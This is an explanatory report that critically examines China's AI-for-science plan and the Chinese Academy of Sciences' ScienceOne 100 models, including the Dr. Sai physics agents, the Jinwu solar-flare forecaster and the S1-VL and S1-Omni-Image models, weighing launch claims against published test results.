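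*China's AI push* (Tian, 2025), a commentary for the state broadcaster CGTN by the head of a Chinese AI think tank, makes the more ambitious claim that AI changes the scientific method. It argues that scientists used to start from a hypothesis and test it, but with AI they can look for patterns in large amounts of data first and check them afterwards. Tian points to recent Nobel Prizes for AI researchers. But the chemistry prize for AlphaFold, as Goodrich notes, recognised a tool with one well-defined function, so it is weak support for a change in the method of science as a whole.

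Technological self-reliance is the main theme of the plan's section on science. The government wants China to depend less on other countries for chips, software, instruments, journals and scientific data. Its reasons are growing protectionism and more intense rivalry between major countries, which the plan describes in its account of the world situation. The sentence on AI for science does not mention self-reliance, but the chapter on computing power calls for hardware and software that China can control.

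ScienceOne partly fits this aim. It builds on Chinese language models and uses some Chinese hardware, but its first version also included two foreign models, AlphaFold and MatterGen. The plan does not rule out using foreign models. It also calls for joint research with foreign scientists, their access to major Chinese facilities, and secure ways to send research data across borders.

Economic growth is another reason. The plan uses the term "new quality productive forces" (新质生产力), an official expression for growth from advanced technology, and science is expected to produce new industries. This helps explain why the sentence on AI for science mentions new materials, new energy and 6G but not astronomy or mathematics, two of ScienceOne 100's eight disciplines.

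The plan came amid competition with the United States. Meicen Sun, a researcher quoted by MIT FutureTech, recalled that five years earlier Chinese science officials had worried mostly about falling too far behind, whereas many researchers found the new plan confident. In November 2025 the Trump administration launched a similar policy, the Genesis Mission, which gives American researchers AI tools for work on biotechnology, critical materials, fusion, quantum technology and semiconductors. Most of these fields are also on the Chinese list. Goodrich argues that American officials have only recently begun to talk about AI for science as a strategic matter, while Chinese institutions have worked on it for more than five years.

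## April 2026: ScienceOne 100 and its results in particle physics and solar forecasting

CAS released ScienceOne 100 in Beijing on 28 April 2026, less than seven weeks after the legislature approved the five-year plan. Besides the models, the release included three functions for researchers in any field. According to Xinhua, more than 50 CAS institutes were already using the system. Research papers describe the particle physics and solar flare models in detail, so readers can compare the models' test results with the claims made at the launch.

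### The foundation model and the shared functions

Shuai and Chu (2026) report in *“磐石100”模型体系发布 为科学研究提供智能支撑* that the team trained the new version of the foundation model on 6.5 million items of research data. Li Xundian describes these items as examples of scientific reasoning. As in 2025, the model came with separate components for waveforms, spectra and fields. The spectra component reads six kinds of signal, including X-ray diffraction, infrared and Raman spectra.

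Li Xundian also says the model can carry out jobs of more than 150 steps, choosing among over 300 research skills, but gives no success rate. That rate matters because even rare mistakes add up over a long job. A model that got 99% of steps right and never corrected a mistake would finish only about 22% of its 150-step jobs without an error.

The first shared function, the literature compass, reads papers and writes reviews, as S1-Literature did. In Li Menghan's *Novel AI model to advance research and redefine innovation landscape* (2026), Zeng Dajun called it the most widely used function. CAS claims an accuracy of 90%, against about 70% for mainstream international systems, and attributes the difference to cross-checking and validation in several steps. The article doesn't name the other systems or the test. Zhao later called the 90% figure the accuracy of "evidence attribution", which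 presumably means how often a cited source supports the statement attached to it. If so, about 20 citations in a review with 200 would not support their statements, and the figure would not measure whether the review had missed important papers.

Innovation evaluation follows developments in research and industry, and suggests which problems are important and which directions look promising. Such advice is hard to test, because it may take years to learn whether a direction was worth pursuing. With the agent factory, researchers describe a job in ordinary language, and the software picks the tools and skills and runs them in order. Zeng said that users can adjust a task while it runs and that the system shortens research time by more than 60%, again without explaining how this was measured.

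### The eight discipline models

Li Xundian names the eight models and their tasks, and Xinhua's photographs of the launch show which institutes presented them. The table's last column shows what CAS reported at the launch.

| Discipline | Model | CAS institute | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Dayan Zhizheng (大衍智证) | Academy of Mathematics and Systems Science | Prove theorems and solve partial differential equations | Over 260,000 combinatorial identities |
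| Physics | Dr. Sai (赛博士) | Institute of High Energy Physics | Analyse particle collisions | Over 11 new decay modes |
| Materials science | Zhurong (祝融) | Shanghai Institute of Ceramics | Design materials for extreme conditions | Development time cut from years to days |
| Astronomy | Jinwu (金乌) | National Astronomical Observatories | Forecast solar flares | 100% of X-class flares caught |
| Environmental science | Yuheng (禹衡) | Shanghai Advanced Research Institute | Account for carbon emissions | System with 208 terabytes of data |
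| Aerospace | Linkong (临空) | Aerospace Information Research Institute | Simulate conditions 20 to 100 km above the ground | Solutions for leaking balloons and reusable platforms |
| Geosciences | Kunyuan (坤元) | Institute of Geographic Sciences and Natural Resources Research | Map landforms and estimate soil carbon | Landform map of the Qinghai-Tibet Plateau |
| Biology | Digital Cell (数字细胞) | Institute of Zoology | Model cells to find drug targets | Three new targets in 30 days |

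Several of these results are hard to judge from the launch reports. A program can produce many correct identities (equations that always hold) without any of them being useful to mathematicians. Li Xundian writes that experiments confirmed the three drug targets (molecules in the body that a drug could act on), but does not name the targets or describe the experiments. Liu Jianjun of the ceramics institute told Li Menghan that a new high-performance material traditionally takes about 15 years to develop. The reduction from years to days probably refers to the design stage, since making a material and testing it under extreme conditions can hardly be done in days.

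CAS presents the foundation model as the base of the whole system, but the discipline models depend on it to different degrees. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China unveils large model for carbon emission accounting* (2026) describes the carbon model as built on ScienceOne. The published versions of the other two models with detailed sources use different language models. The flare model started as Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, and Dr. Sai ran on Alibaba's Qwen3-max and DeepSeek-v3.2. Dr. Sai is also older than ScienceOne, and its first user interface dates from July 2024. Its developers can switch language models, so they may have moved it to ScienceOne for the launch. Even so, the test results below are evidence about the two institutes' work and provide little evidence about ScienceOne's own foundation model.

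### What the Beijing Spectrometer records

The Beijing Spectrometer is a particle detector at a collider that smashes electrons into positrons, their antimatter counterparts. The energy of a collision can create particles that decay almost at once. The detector measures the paths, momenta and energies of the particles that fly out, and physicists use these measurements to work out what the collision created.

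One of the particles they study is the J/ψ, which consists of a charm quark and its antiquark. The detector has recorded more than 10 billion of them, according to *New data analysis methods at the Beijing Spectrometer Ⅲ* (Li Ke and Yuan Changzheng, 2025). A J/ψ can decay into many different sets of particles. Each set is called a decay mode, and the share of decays that produce it is the mode's branching fraction. For example, about 6% of J/ψ particles decay into an electron and a positron.

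To find such decays, physicists add up the energies *E* and momenta *p* of an electron and a positron and calculate the mass of the particle they could have come from:

m = √(E² − p²)

The formula uses units in which the speed of light is 1. Pairs that really came from a J/ψ cluster around its mass, about 3.097 GeV, while unrelated pairs spread out smoothly. On a graph the J/ψ decays therefore form a peak on top of a background, and the size of the peak gives the number of decays, N. Dr. Sai's tests use J/ψ particles that come from a heavier relative, the ψ(2S), and the branching fraction is then

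B = N / (N₀ × ε × B′)

Here N₀ is the number of ψ(2S) particles, ε is the share of the decays that the detector records and the selection criteria keep, and B′ is the branching fraction for the rest of the decay chain. With invented numbers, 100 million ψ(2S) particles, an ε of 50%, a B′ of 35% and a peak containing 1.05 million decays give a branching fraction of 6%.

Each step involves programming, simulation and checking, and a full analysis can take months or years. Li Ke's 2026 slides on Dr. Sai, *LLM-based human-AI collaboration for HEP* (high-energy physics), report more than 700 physics results from about 700 people in 14 years. The team hopes Dr. Sai will go through all the known channels quickly whenever the detector delivers new data.

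### From a request to an analysis

A physicist types a request in ordinary language, such as to measure a certain decay at a certain energy and plot the mass of the J/ψ. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DrSai*, describe six agents that share the work. In outline, they proceed as follows:

1. The Host reads the request and calls the other agents when it needs them.
2. The Planner turns the request into a standard plan of twelve steps.
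3. The Coder writes the settings, such as which particles to look for and how to select them. The system inserts these into ready-made programs.
4. The Tester sends the simulation and analysis jobs to a computing cluster, where they typically run for a few hours.
5. The Coder chooses what to plot and fit, and the Tester runs the programs that separate the peak from the background.
6. The agents calculate the branching fraction and part of its uncertainty, with a Calculator for formulas and a Reflector to check that the result makes sense.

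If a step fails, the agent can use the error message to try again, up to nine times.

People did much of the work. They wrote the program templates, the analysis tools and the twelve-step plan in advance, and experts set key parameters after the language model proposed a solution. The Planner is instructed to ignore details of the request and follow the template. When the team switched off the function that turns settings into programs, the success rate at that stage fell to 0%. He and colleagues conclude that, in work with fairly fixed steps, the models now struggle less with reasoning than with giving the software exactly the input it needs. Physicists' practical experience is also hard to write down in a form that an agent can use.

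Results also varied by language model. The team ran ten requests ten times each on eight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu and OpenAI. With retries, Qwen3-max and DeepSeek-v3.2 completed most steps almost every time, while GPT-4o often chose the right tool but gave it settings in the wrong format. A run counted as a success if it produced two plots, one of the data and one of the fit, whether or not the final number was right.

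The team checked the numbers using a simulation of 107.7 million ψ(2S) particles with known branching fractions. Dr. Sai came close in ten decay modes. It measured 5.77% for the decay into an electron and a positron (true value 5.97%) and 0.0022% for the rarest decay (true value 0.0026%). It did much worse when the J/ψ decay itself produced a pair of charged pions, because the ψ(2S) also releases such a pair and the system can confuse the two pairs. For one of these modes, its result was 55% too high. The team reported two modes of this kind separately from the ten.

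### The claim of more than 11 new decay modes

Li Xundian reports that Dr. Sai has discovered more than 11 new decay modes at the spectrometer and solved the problem of analysing data with a high background. The article does not name the decays, give their statistical significance or cite any publication.

Significance measures how unlikely it is that background alone produced a peak. For a simple count, it is roughly the number of extra events divided by the square root of the expected background. If physicists expected 100 background events and saw 150, the excess would be 50/√100, or about five standard deviations. Particle physicists usually require at least five standard deviations before they claim a discovery, because chance alone produces such an excess only about once in 3.5 million tries. A strict threshold is more important in an automated search because, among 1,000 decay modes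 that do not exist, one or two would show an excess of three standard deviations by chance.

Physicists who used AI in a narrower role provided this kind of evidence for a discovery at the same detector. Peking University reported in January 2025 that its researchers and their partners had seen a Λc⁺ particle decay into a neutron, a positron and a neutrino for the first time. They trained a neural network to recognise the traces neutrons leave in the detector, and used real data to calibrate it and estimate its errors. The statistical significance exceeded ten standard deviations, and the team published the result in *Nature Communications*.

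He and colleagues report no new decay modes. To test the system, they added some exotic decays to their simulation, including one of a J/ψ into a proton and an electron, which would violate known conservation laws. The paper describes work on real data as "in progress". It also omits four of the nine sources of error that a published analysis would have to cover, including backgrounds that form a peak and can be mistaken for a signal. This omission is hard to reconcile with the claim that Dr. Sai has solved the problem of high backgrounds.

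The timing also raises doubts. Li Ke's January 2026 slides describe a prototype for simple analyses and set June 2026 as the target for people and Dr. Sai to work together on real ones, but CAS announced the new decay modes in April. These could be early candidates that the spectrometer's physicists are still checking, or they could come from analyses that people led with Dr. Sai's help. Outsiders cannot rerun the work because only members of the spectrometer collaboration have access to Dr. Sai and the data. Without a list of the decays and their statistical significance, the claim is much weaker evidence than the tests on simulated data, which show that Dr. Sai can repeat a well-understood type of measurement.

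The institute nevertheless plans to use the approach more widely. *AI Agents, Language, Deep Learning and the Next Revolution in Science* (2026) describes Dr. Sai as a system that works under human supervision and foresees its use at CEPC, a planned Chinese collider. In January 2026 the institute also held a training session on a related agent for the China Spallation Neutron Source, according to IHEP's *AI Technology Leads New Paradigm in Scientific Research at Large-scale Facilities* (2026).

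### How Jinwu forecasts a solar flare

Astronomers sort solar flares by peak X-ray brightness into classes A, B, C, M and X, each ten times stronger than the one before. According to *Verification of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center solar flare forecast (1998-2024)* (2025), M- and X-class flares can disrupt radio and radar on the sunlit side of the Earth. These flares often come with plasma eruptions, which can cause geomagnetic storms if they head towards the Earth.

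Flares occur in active regions, where the Sun's magnetic field is strong and complicated. The flare model, named after a sun bird in Chinese mythology, makes predictions for one active region at a time. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *JW-Flare*, gave it 15 magnetic maps of the region, taken 12 minutes apart, each with the total magnetic flux and the length of the line along which the field changes direction. A written prompt specifies a flare strength, and the model outputs A if it predicts such a flare in the next 24 hours or B if it doesn't. The team trained separate versions for flares of class X, class M5 and above, and class C and above.

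Training the X-class version took about 15 hours on a single graphics card, since the team adjusted only a small part of the Qwen model. The main difficulty was that X-class flares are so rare that a model can be right almost every time by always predicting no flare. To counter this, the team repeated each X-class example 30 times and kept only a tenth of the examples without a flare. Without this step, the model correctly predicted 6 X-class cases and missed 71. The two magnetic measurements helped much less, since the model still correctly predicted 75 of 79 cases without them.

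### What "100% of X-class flares" means

Three measures are useful for judging such forecasts:

- Recall is the share of actual flares that the model predicted.
- Precision is the share of alarms that a flare followed.
- The true skill statistic (TSS) is recall minus the share of flare-free cases in which the model raised an alarm. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that never raises an alarm scores 0.

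An invented example shows how far apart they can be. Flares occur on 20 of 1,000 days, and an eager forecaster raises 200 alarms and catches all 20. Recall is 20/20, or 100%, but precision is 20/200, or 10%. The other 180 alarms fall on the 980 days without a flare, so the TSS is 1 − 180/980, or about 0.82. The table compares this forecaster with two others.

| Invented forecaster | Alarms | Flare days caught | Recall | Precision | Days judged correctly | TSS |
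|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 200 | 20 | 100% | 10% | 82% | 0.82 |
| Careful | 30 | 15 | 75% | 50% | 98% | 0.73 |
| Silent | 0 | 0 | 0% | None | 98% | 0 |

The eager forecaster has the highest TSS despite 180 false alarms. When flares are rare, false alarms make up a small share of the many quiet days and hardly lower the score.

The flare model's test set contained 18,949 samples, of which 79 preceded an X-class flare. The model raised an alarm for all 79, but it also raised 937 false alarms, so its precision was 7.8%. Its TSS was 1 − 937/18,870, or 0.95. CAS reported this score and the 100% detection rate in April 2026.

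Smaller flares followed 843 of the false alarms (290 of class M and 553 of class C), and no flare followed the other 94. Shao and colleagues also tested a smaller model, InternVL2-4B, which caught 76 of the 79 and raised only 502 false alarms. Its TSS was slightly lower, at 0.935, but some users might prefer it for having fewer false alarms.

Each of the 79 samples covers three hours and takes its label from the strongest flare in the following 24 hours, so a single flare can account for several samples. The samples may therefore represent fewer than 79 flares, although the paper's summary describes them as 79 separate flares. The training and test data both come from 2010 to 2018, so the 100% is a result on past observations and does not mean that the model predicted every X-class flare in real time.

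The model performed worse on newer data. For January to June 2024, a period of high solar activity, it detected 236 flare samples and missed 95, a recall of 71%. It raised 1,732 false alarms, and its TSS was 0.64. Shao and colleagues do not give the flare class for this test, so the drop from 0.95 may partly reflect a different task. They attribute the drop to changes in the Sun's activity and the years between the training data and the test. They planned to add data from more years, and *JW-FD_V2*, a 15-year dataset for flare forecasting, followed in August 2026.

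The model's advantage over earlier methods is also less clear than the headline figure suggests. The best earlier TSS the paper lists for X-class flares is 0.76, but it comes from a different dataset. The team compared methods on the same data only for flares of class C and above. There, the model had a TSS of 0.60 when given a single image, compared with 0.56 for an ordinary image-recognition network.

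### The linked telescope

Li Xundian reports that the Jinwu project includes an intelligent telescope that observes on its own. Shuai and Chu write that the aim is to forecast flares automatically using data from China's own instruments, and that astronomy could move from studying events afterwards to issuing real-time warnings. A forecast might be used to choose which active region the telescope watches before a flare begins. Neither article gives observations or results from the telescope.

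The paper includes two small tests on data from Chinese instruments, using the version of the model that needs only one image. This version recognised 400 of 483 flare samples from a telescope at the Huairou observing station near Beijing and 289 of 291 from a Chinese solar satellite. But neither test included samples without flares, so a model that always predicted a flare would have scored 100% in both.

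A false alarm takes up some of a telescope's observing time, but in the main test nine out of ten false alarms were followed by a smaller flare that may be worth recording anyway. A satellite operator who took precautions against an X-class flare at every alarm would do so needlessly more than nine times out of ten.

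## April to June 2026: models that read, draw and edit scientific images

S1-VL, which the ScienceOne team published in the same month as ScienceOne 100, can return to an image while it works on a question, and crop and enlarge part of it. The flare model, by contrast, takes in its magnetic maps once and answers A or B. S1-Omni-Image, which is built on S1-VL and adds drawing and editing, followed in June. Omni, also built on S1-VL, followed in July.

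### How S1-VL examines an image

Most models that accept images convert an image into hidden states once and then reason in words. If a faint line or a tiny label is lost in that step, the model cannot recover it. S1-VL also works like this by default, for example when it solves a mechanics problem with a diagram. In its other mode, called thinking with images, it writes Python code to crop, enlarge or mark the image, then looks at the result. OpenAI's o3 was one of the first models to do this.

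One example in *S1-VL* is an electron diffraction pattern of a steel. An electron microscope sends a beam through a thin sample, and the regularly spaced atoms scatter the electrons into bright rings. The task is to work out the size of the small cube of atoms that repeats throughout the metal. The loop runs as follows:

1. The model receives the image along with its file path, width and height, so that it can refer to positions in pixels.
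2. It writes code that fits circles to the rings and measures their radii.
3. An isolated computing environment without internet access runs the code, for up to 60 seconds, and returns the marked image or the measurements.
4. The model reads the result. It can then write more code, with the earlier results still in memory, or give its answer.

The loop ends when the model answers without calling the tool, or after eight turns.

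The last step requires Bragg's law, which for small angles gives the distance between layers of atoms as d = λL/R, where λ is the wavelength of the electrons, L is the distance from the sample to the detector and R is the radius of the ring. In this type of steel, the innermost ring comes from layers that are a/√2 apart, where a is the edge of the cube. A distance of 0.201 nanometres would give a = 0.284 nanometres, which was S1-VL's answer. The value for pure iron is about 0.287 nanometres.

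The paper also shows two cases in which the model cropped the wrong part of an image. In the first, the model had to read the number on a small blue tag. It cropped a piece of wall, noticed the mistake and found the tag on its second try. In the second, it had to identify a face marked with a red rectangle. Its crop missed the face, but it still correctly answered "George Washington". The team attributes the correct answer to the model's general knowledge. A benchmark that checks only the final answer would count this as a success, so high scores on such a benchmark do not prove that the model found the right part of the image.

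### Examples in which image operations add nothing

To teach the second mode, the team collected examples from two open datasets, Thyme and V-Thinker, and made others itself. Many such examples are poor, with repeated crops of the same region, blank images or code that does something other than what the text describes. The team applied six checks:

- The code has the right format.
- The reasoning supports the answer.
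- The intermediate images are not blank.
- Each image matches the text about it.
- The last image contains the evidence needed for the answer.
- The steps do not repeat one another.

In some examples that passed all six, the image operations contributed nothing because the cropped region was irrelevant or the question could be answered without it. The team deleted the image steps from these examples, kept the written reasoning and used them to train the text mode. The training data therefore included both cases where zooming in helped and cases where it was unnecessary.

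Without this step, the score on Galaxy-10, a test in which the model sorts galaxies into ten shapes, fell from 42.45 to 34.73, and the score on the medical test GMAI-MMBench fell from 58.40 to 51.35. The model kept calling the tool unnecessarily, which interrupted its reasoning. Leaving out the six checks lowered scores more on high-resolution images, where the score on HRBench-4K fell from 85.00 to 80.25.

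### The four training stages

The team started from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and trained it in four stages, on at most 64 Nvidia A100 processors:

1. Supervised training on 685,000 examples, mostly from six sciences, with some general images so that the model would not lose its ordinary abilities.
2. Supervised training on 60,000 correct solutions to hard science problems and 72,000 examples of thinking with images. For the latter, the team trained the model only on the last use of the tool and the final answer, because early crops are often tentative.
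3. Reinforcement learning on 20,000 science problems that an earlier version had solved in fewer than four of ten attempts.
4. Reinforcement learning on 10,000 image problems, with the model's code running during training.

In the third stage, the reward combined checks of format, rules for each subject (such as whether the number and the unit are right) and the judgement of another language model. The fourth stage used this formula:

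R = 0.5 × correctness + 0.3 × consistency + 0.1 × economy + 0.1 × tool bonus

The consistency score measures whether the reasoning leads to the answer and whether the last crop shows what was needed to answer the question. The economy score is highest for a single tool call and falls to zero at eight. Any answer that used the tool gets the bonus. A wrong answer scores 0, and a badly formatted one scores −1.

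The team added the bonus after its first formula taught the model never to use the tool, because answers with no tool calls got full marks for economy. With the bonus, a correct and consistent answer scores 1.0 with one call, 0.9 with eight and at most 0.8 with none, even if the question needed no zooming. The team criticises earlier models for rewarding tool use indiscriminately, but its own final stage does much the same. Any restraint in the model's tool use must come mainly from the earlier stages.

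### SAPO and GRPO

Both reinforcement learning stages use Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization (SAPO), a variant of a widely used method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). With either method, the model writes a group of answers to the same question and learns from the differences between their rewards. *Smooth Gate Functions for Soft Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) defines the advantage of an answer with reward R as

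A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight answers are correct and get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely.

Large changes can destabilise the model, so both methods track a ratio r for every token, which is its probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. GRPO maximises

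min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" holds r within the stated limits. If ε is 0.2, a token in a good answer has its full effect on training at r = 1.19 and none at r = 1.21.

SAPO replaces this sudden stop with a gradual one. In the form that *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) gives, it maximises the average over all tokens and answers of

f(r) × A, with f(r) = (4/τ) × σ(τ(r − 1)) and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

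The slope of f determines how much a token affects training. *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), which introduced the method, gives this slope as sech²(τ(r − 1)/2). With τ = 1, the slope is 1 when r = 1, 0.98 when r = 1.3, 0.42 when r = 3 and 0.07 when r = 5. A token with r far from 1 therefore counts for less but still has some effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual settings as τ = 1 for answers above the group's average and τ = 1.05 for those below it, which makes the effect of tokens in below-average answers fade slightly faster.

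The ScienceOne team says it chose SAPO partly because a few unusual tokens can make GRPO discard the learning signal from a whole answer. That objection fits another method, GSPO, better, because GRPO clips each token separately while GSPO clips whole answers, according to *ARLArena* (2026). *ARLArena* also found that clipping whole answers was a key to stable training for agents that work over many turns, and warned that a few extreme tokens can still destabilize training under SAPO. S1-VL's fourth stage is this kind of multi-turn training. The team reports no run with GRPO or GSPO, so its scores cannot show how much SAPO helped.

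### S1-VL's scores

The team tested S1-VL on eight science benchmarks and five that require close inspection of images. Higher scores are better. The last column gives the best score among the other models in the paper.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL-32B (base) | After stage 2 | After stage 4 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (many subjects) | 76.00 | 82.50 | 83.40 | 82.00 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
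| SFE (scientific charts) | 37.50 | 42.58 | 43.10 | 44.06 (GPT-5) |
| MathVision | 71.51 | 75.89 | 77.70 | 75.66 (GPT-5) |
| Physics | 41.71 | 43.80 | 54.35 | 48.34 (GPT-5) |
| ScienceOlympiad | 22.35 | 33.00 | 33.50 | 41.38 (GPT-5) |
| VRSBench (aerial and satellite images) | 68.41 | 72.34 | 74.32 | 68.94 (Qwen3-VL-235B) |
| GMAI-MMBench (medicine) | 53.36 | 58.40 | 62.13 | 60.32 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
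| Galaxy-10 | 30.44 | 42.45 | 51.52 | 57.72 (GPT-5) |
| HRBench-4K | 82.63 | 85.00 | 91.38 | 83.90 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| HRBench-8K | 77.00 | 85.10 | 93.50 | 81.50 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| MME-RealWorld-CN | 61.21 | 72.00 | 77.70 | 70.80 (Skywork-R1V4) |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 47.94 | 60.80 | 67.10 | 59.30 (Skywork-R1V4) |
| V* (finding small objects) | 86.91 | 90.00 | 92.70 | 88.00 (Skywork-R1V4) |

S1-VL beat its base model on every benchmark, a clearer gain than S1-Base's over its starting models in 2025. Reinforcement learning accounts for most of the improvement in physics but almost none on ScienceOlympiad, a set of competition problems. On that test, S1-VL also trailed Intern-S1 and the larger Qwen3-VL-235B, which both scored 36.47.

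For four of the benchmarks, the team also published scores after the third stage:

| Training | GMAI-MMBench | Galaxy-10 | HRBench-4K | MME-RealWorld-CN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 53.36 | 30.44 | 82.63 | 61.21 |
| Stages 1 and 2 | 58.40 | 42.45 | 85.00 | 72.00 |
| Stages 1 to 3 | 62.10 | 49.55 | 86.40 | 73.60 |
| Stages 1 to 4 | 62.13 | 51.52 | 91.38 | 77.70 |

The third stage mainly improved the model's performance on scientific tasks, and the fourth mainly improved its ability to inspect images closely. When the team skipped the third stage, the model's Galaxy-10 score stayed at 42.45 even after the fourth.

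S1-VL's largest leads over other companies' models are on the last five benchmarks, but these mostly contain everyday scenes and other general images. On SFE, which tests the reading of scientific charts, S1-VL gained little from reinforcement learning and scored below GPT-5 and Intern-S1. The paper does not mention giving GPT-5 or Gemini a tool for zooming in, so part of S1-VL's lead on high-resolution images may come from the tool. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 had also come out the year before.

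### How S1-Omni-Image plans a picture in words

S1-Omni-Image first writes a plan for the picture and a short reply, then outputs a marker that determines whether the program draws a new image or edits an existing one. An ordinary image generator turns a request directly into a picture, which often works for a landscape, but a diagram of a cell is wrong if one arrow points the wrong way.

The image generator is Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, another open Alibaba model, with about 20 billion parameters. It is designed to take lists of 3,584 numbers from a different language model, while each of S1-VL's hidden states has 5,120. The team therefore trained a small network to convert the hidden states of the request, the plan and the reply into input the generator can use.

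The generator learns by a method called flow matching. A training step takes a finished image in compressed form and mixes it with random noise:

z = t × image + (1 − t) × noise

Here t lies between 0 and 1. The generator takes the mixture and the translated hidden states as input and predicts the difference between the image and the noise. To draw something new, it starts from pure noise and moves step by step in the direction it predicts.

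Training took three stages. The team first taught S1-VL to write the plans, using 314,000 examples, of which 61% concern editing, 33% drawing and 6% understanding images. It then trained the translating network on 40,000 written prompts. Finally, it trained that network and the generator together on the 294,000 drawing and editing examples.

In one example from *S1-Omni-Image*, a user asks for a three-column diagram of a program that merges two photographs. The model's plan sets out the columns, headings, arrows and a legend, but it makes two ellipses blue where the user wanted blue and red. It also fills the third column, for which the user gave only a title, with specific components such as a "Restormer Block". A researcher would have to check such additions before using the figure in a paper.

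There is little evidence that planning improves the drawings. *S1-Omni-Image* compares only one diagram made with a plan to one made without, and the planned diagram is better organised. The later paper, *S1-Omni*, relies on the scores in the next table. Omni and Qwen-Image use the same type of generator, so the paper attributes Omni's higher scores to the hidden states that guide its generator. But the team had also trained that generator on scientific images, so the higher scores combine the effects of the hidden states and the training.

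Adding the generator made S1-VL worse at reading images. Its MMMU score fell only slightly, from 83.40 to 82.67, but its HRBench-8K score fell from 93.50 to 85.00, which removed the gain from reinforcement learning.

### Results for drawing

Three benchmarks test drawing. GenExam sets exam-style tasks in several subjects, and GPT-5 grades the pictures for content, spelling, readability and logic. TechImage-Bench covers biological, engineering and general diagrams, and OpenAI's o4-mini checks them against a list of criteria. CVTG-2K tests whether the words in an image are correct. All scores are out of 100.

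| Model | GenExam | TechImage-Bench | CVTG-2K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 93.8 | 83.87 | 77.94 |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 92.6 | 78.38 | 77.88 |
| S1-Omni-Image | 53.2 | 61.00 | 80.59 |
| Omni | 51.4 | 60.68 | 80.39 |
| GLM-Image (Z.ai) | 46.1 | 54.47 | 91.16 |
| Qwen-Image (Alibaba) | 23.8 | 51.11 | 72.38 |

GPT-Image-2 scored far higher than Omni on GenExam's scientific drawing test, 93.8 to 51.4. An OpenAI model graded the test, which might have biased the scores towards GPT-Image-2, but Google's image generator scored almost as high, so bias is unlikely to explain the gap. Among the open models, Omni scored more than twice as high as Qwen-Image and beat GLM-Image by a smaller margin.

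Omni is newer than S1-Omni-Image but scored slightly lower on all three tests, so switching to it only to draw figures would not improve results on these benchmarks.

Despite its good CVTG-2K scores, S1-Omni-Image still misspells words, blurs characters and adds or omits strokes, especially in Chinese, which makes up only 12% of its training data. It can make a series of edits, such as recolouring some blocks of a diagram and then inserting a row, but when the instructions are complex it sometimes returns the image almost unchanged. The team has not used reinforcement learning for drawing or editing.

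### Results for editing

The team treats several tasks that usually need separate programs as image editing. To mark a tumour in a brain scan, for example, the model paints it red. A program then picks out the red pixels and compares them with the area that experts marked. The Dice score for this comparison is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two areas, so a perfect match scores 1.

The other measure, peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), compares a whole image with the correct one:

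PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(M² / mean squared error)

M is the full range of possible values. The unit is the decibel (dB), and a value 10 dB higher means the mean squared error is ten times smaller.

The five tests cover these tasks:

- MSD: mark organs and tumours in medical scans (Dice).
- cigRockSEM: mark structures in microscope images of rock (F1, a measure equivalent to Dice for a single marked area).
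- SynthRAD2025: turn a quick, noisy scan into one that resembles a high-quality CT scan (PSNR).
- BCI: show how a sample of breast cancer tissue would look with a different stain (PSNR).
- IXI: sharpen blurred MRI scans of the brain (PSNR).

| Test | Omni | S1-Omni-Image | Specialist for that test | GPT-Image-2 | Nano Banana 2 | Qwen-Image | GLM-Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSD | 0.8496 | 0.8528 | 0.7868 | 0.3787 | 0.3263 | 0.0396 | 0.0442 |
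| cigRockSEM | 0.9823 | 0.9824 | 0.9733 | 0.9001 | 0.8962 | 0.9210 | 0.6394 |
| SynthRAD2025 | 47.87 | 47.92 | 34.78 | 40.49 | 40.08 | 42.03 | 35.00 |
| BCI | 20.38 | 20.67 | 21.16 | 14.30 | 14.33 | 0 | 12.74 |
| IXI | 26.72 | 26.79 | 24.67 | 19.96 | 25.27 | 14.25 | 11.66 |

Omni beat the specialist model and all four general image models on every test except BCI, where the specialist, Pyramid Pix2pix, was 0.78 dB better. Its lead over the general models on MSD is very large, but those models had no special training for the task, whereas the ScienceOne team trained its own models on medical images with marked areas. The comparison therefore shows that the training worked, but not that the other models couldn't learn the same task.

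The comparisons with specialists are weaker than they look. On MSD the specialist is Swin UNETR, which was presented as a model for three-dimensional scans, but the ScienceOne team scored its models on separate two-dimensional slices. The team does not state whether it included slices without the target organ or tumour, which give a model more chances to mark something by mistake. On IXI the specialist is CodeBrain, whose paper's title describes "virtual full-stack scanning" of the brain. This suggests that it is meant to fill in missing types of scan, which is a different task from sharpening a blurred one. The comparison on rock images is simpler because they are two-dimensional to begin with, but Omni's lead there is only 0.009.

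### Did the specialist on SynthRAD2025 take the same test?

SynthRAD2025 was a radiotherapy competition. Doctors need a CT scan to calculate the radiation dose, but the scanner attached to a treatment machine produces a poorer image, called cone-beam CT. Competitors wrote programs to turn cone-beam or MRI scans into CT scans.

The specialist model in the table scored 34.78 dB at reconstructing CT scans, lower than all four general image models. If both figures use the same scale, Qwen-Image's 42.03 dB would mean its mean squared error was about a fifth of the specialist's. But Qwen-Image almost completely failed to mark organs and scored zero on the tissue stains, which makes its CT result hard to believe.

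*S1-Omni* states that the team followed the competition's official rules for PSNR, measuring errors in Hounsfield units, the standard scale for CT, and only inside the body. It also states that the team processed the scans as two-dimensional slices. Averaging PSNR across slices can give a higher score than calculating it for the whole scan, which would matter if the specialist's figure comes from whole scans. For example, if a scan had two slices, one at 50 dB and one at 35 dB, their average would be 42.5 dB, but the PSNR for all the pixels together would be only 37.9 dB, because most of the error is in the worse slice.

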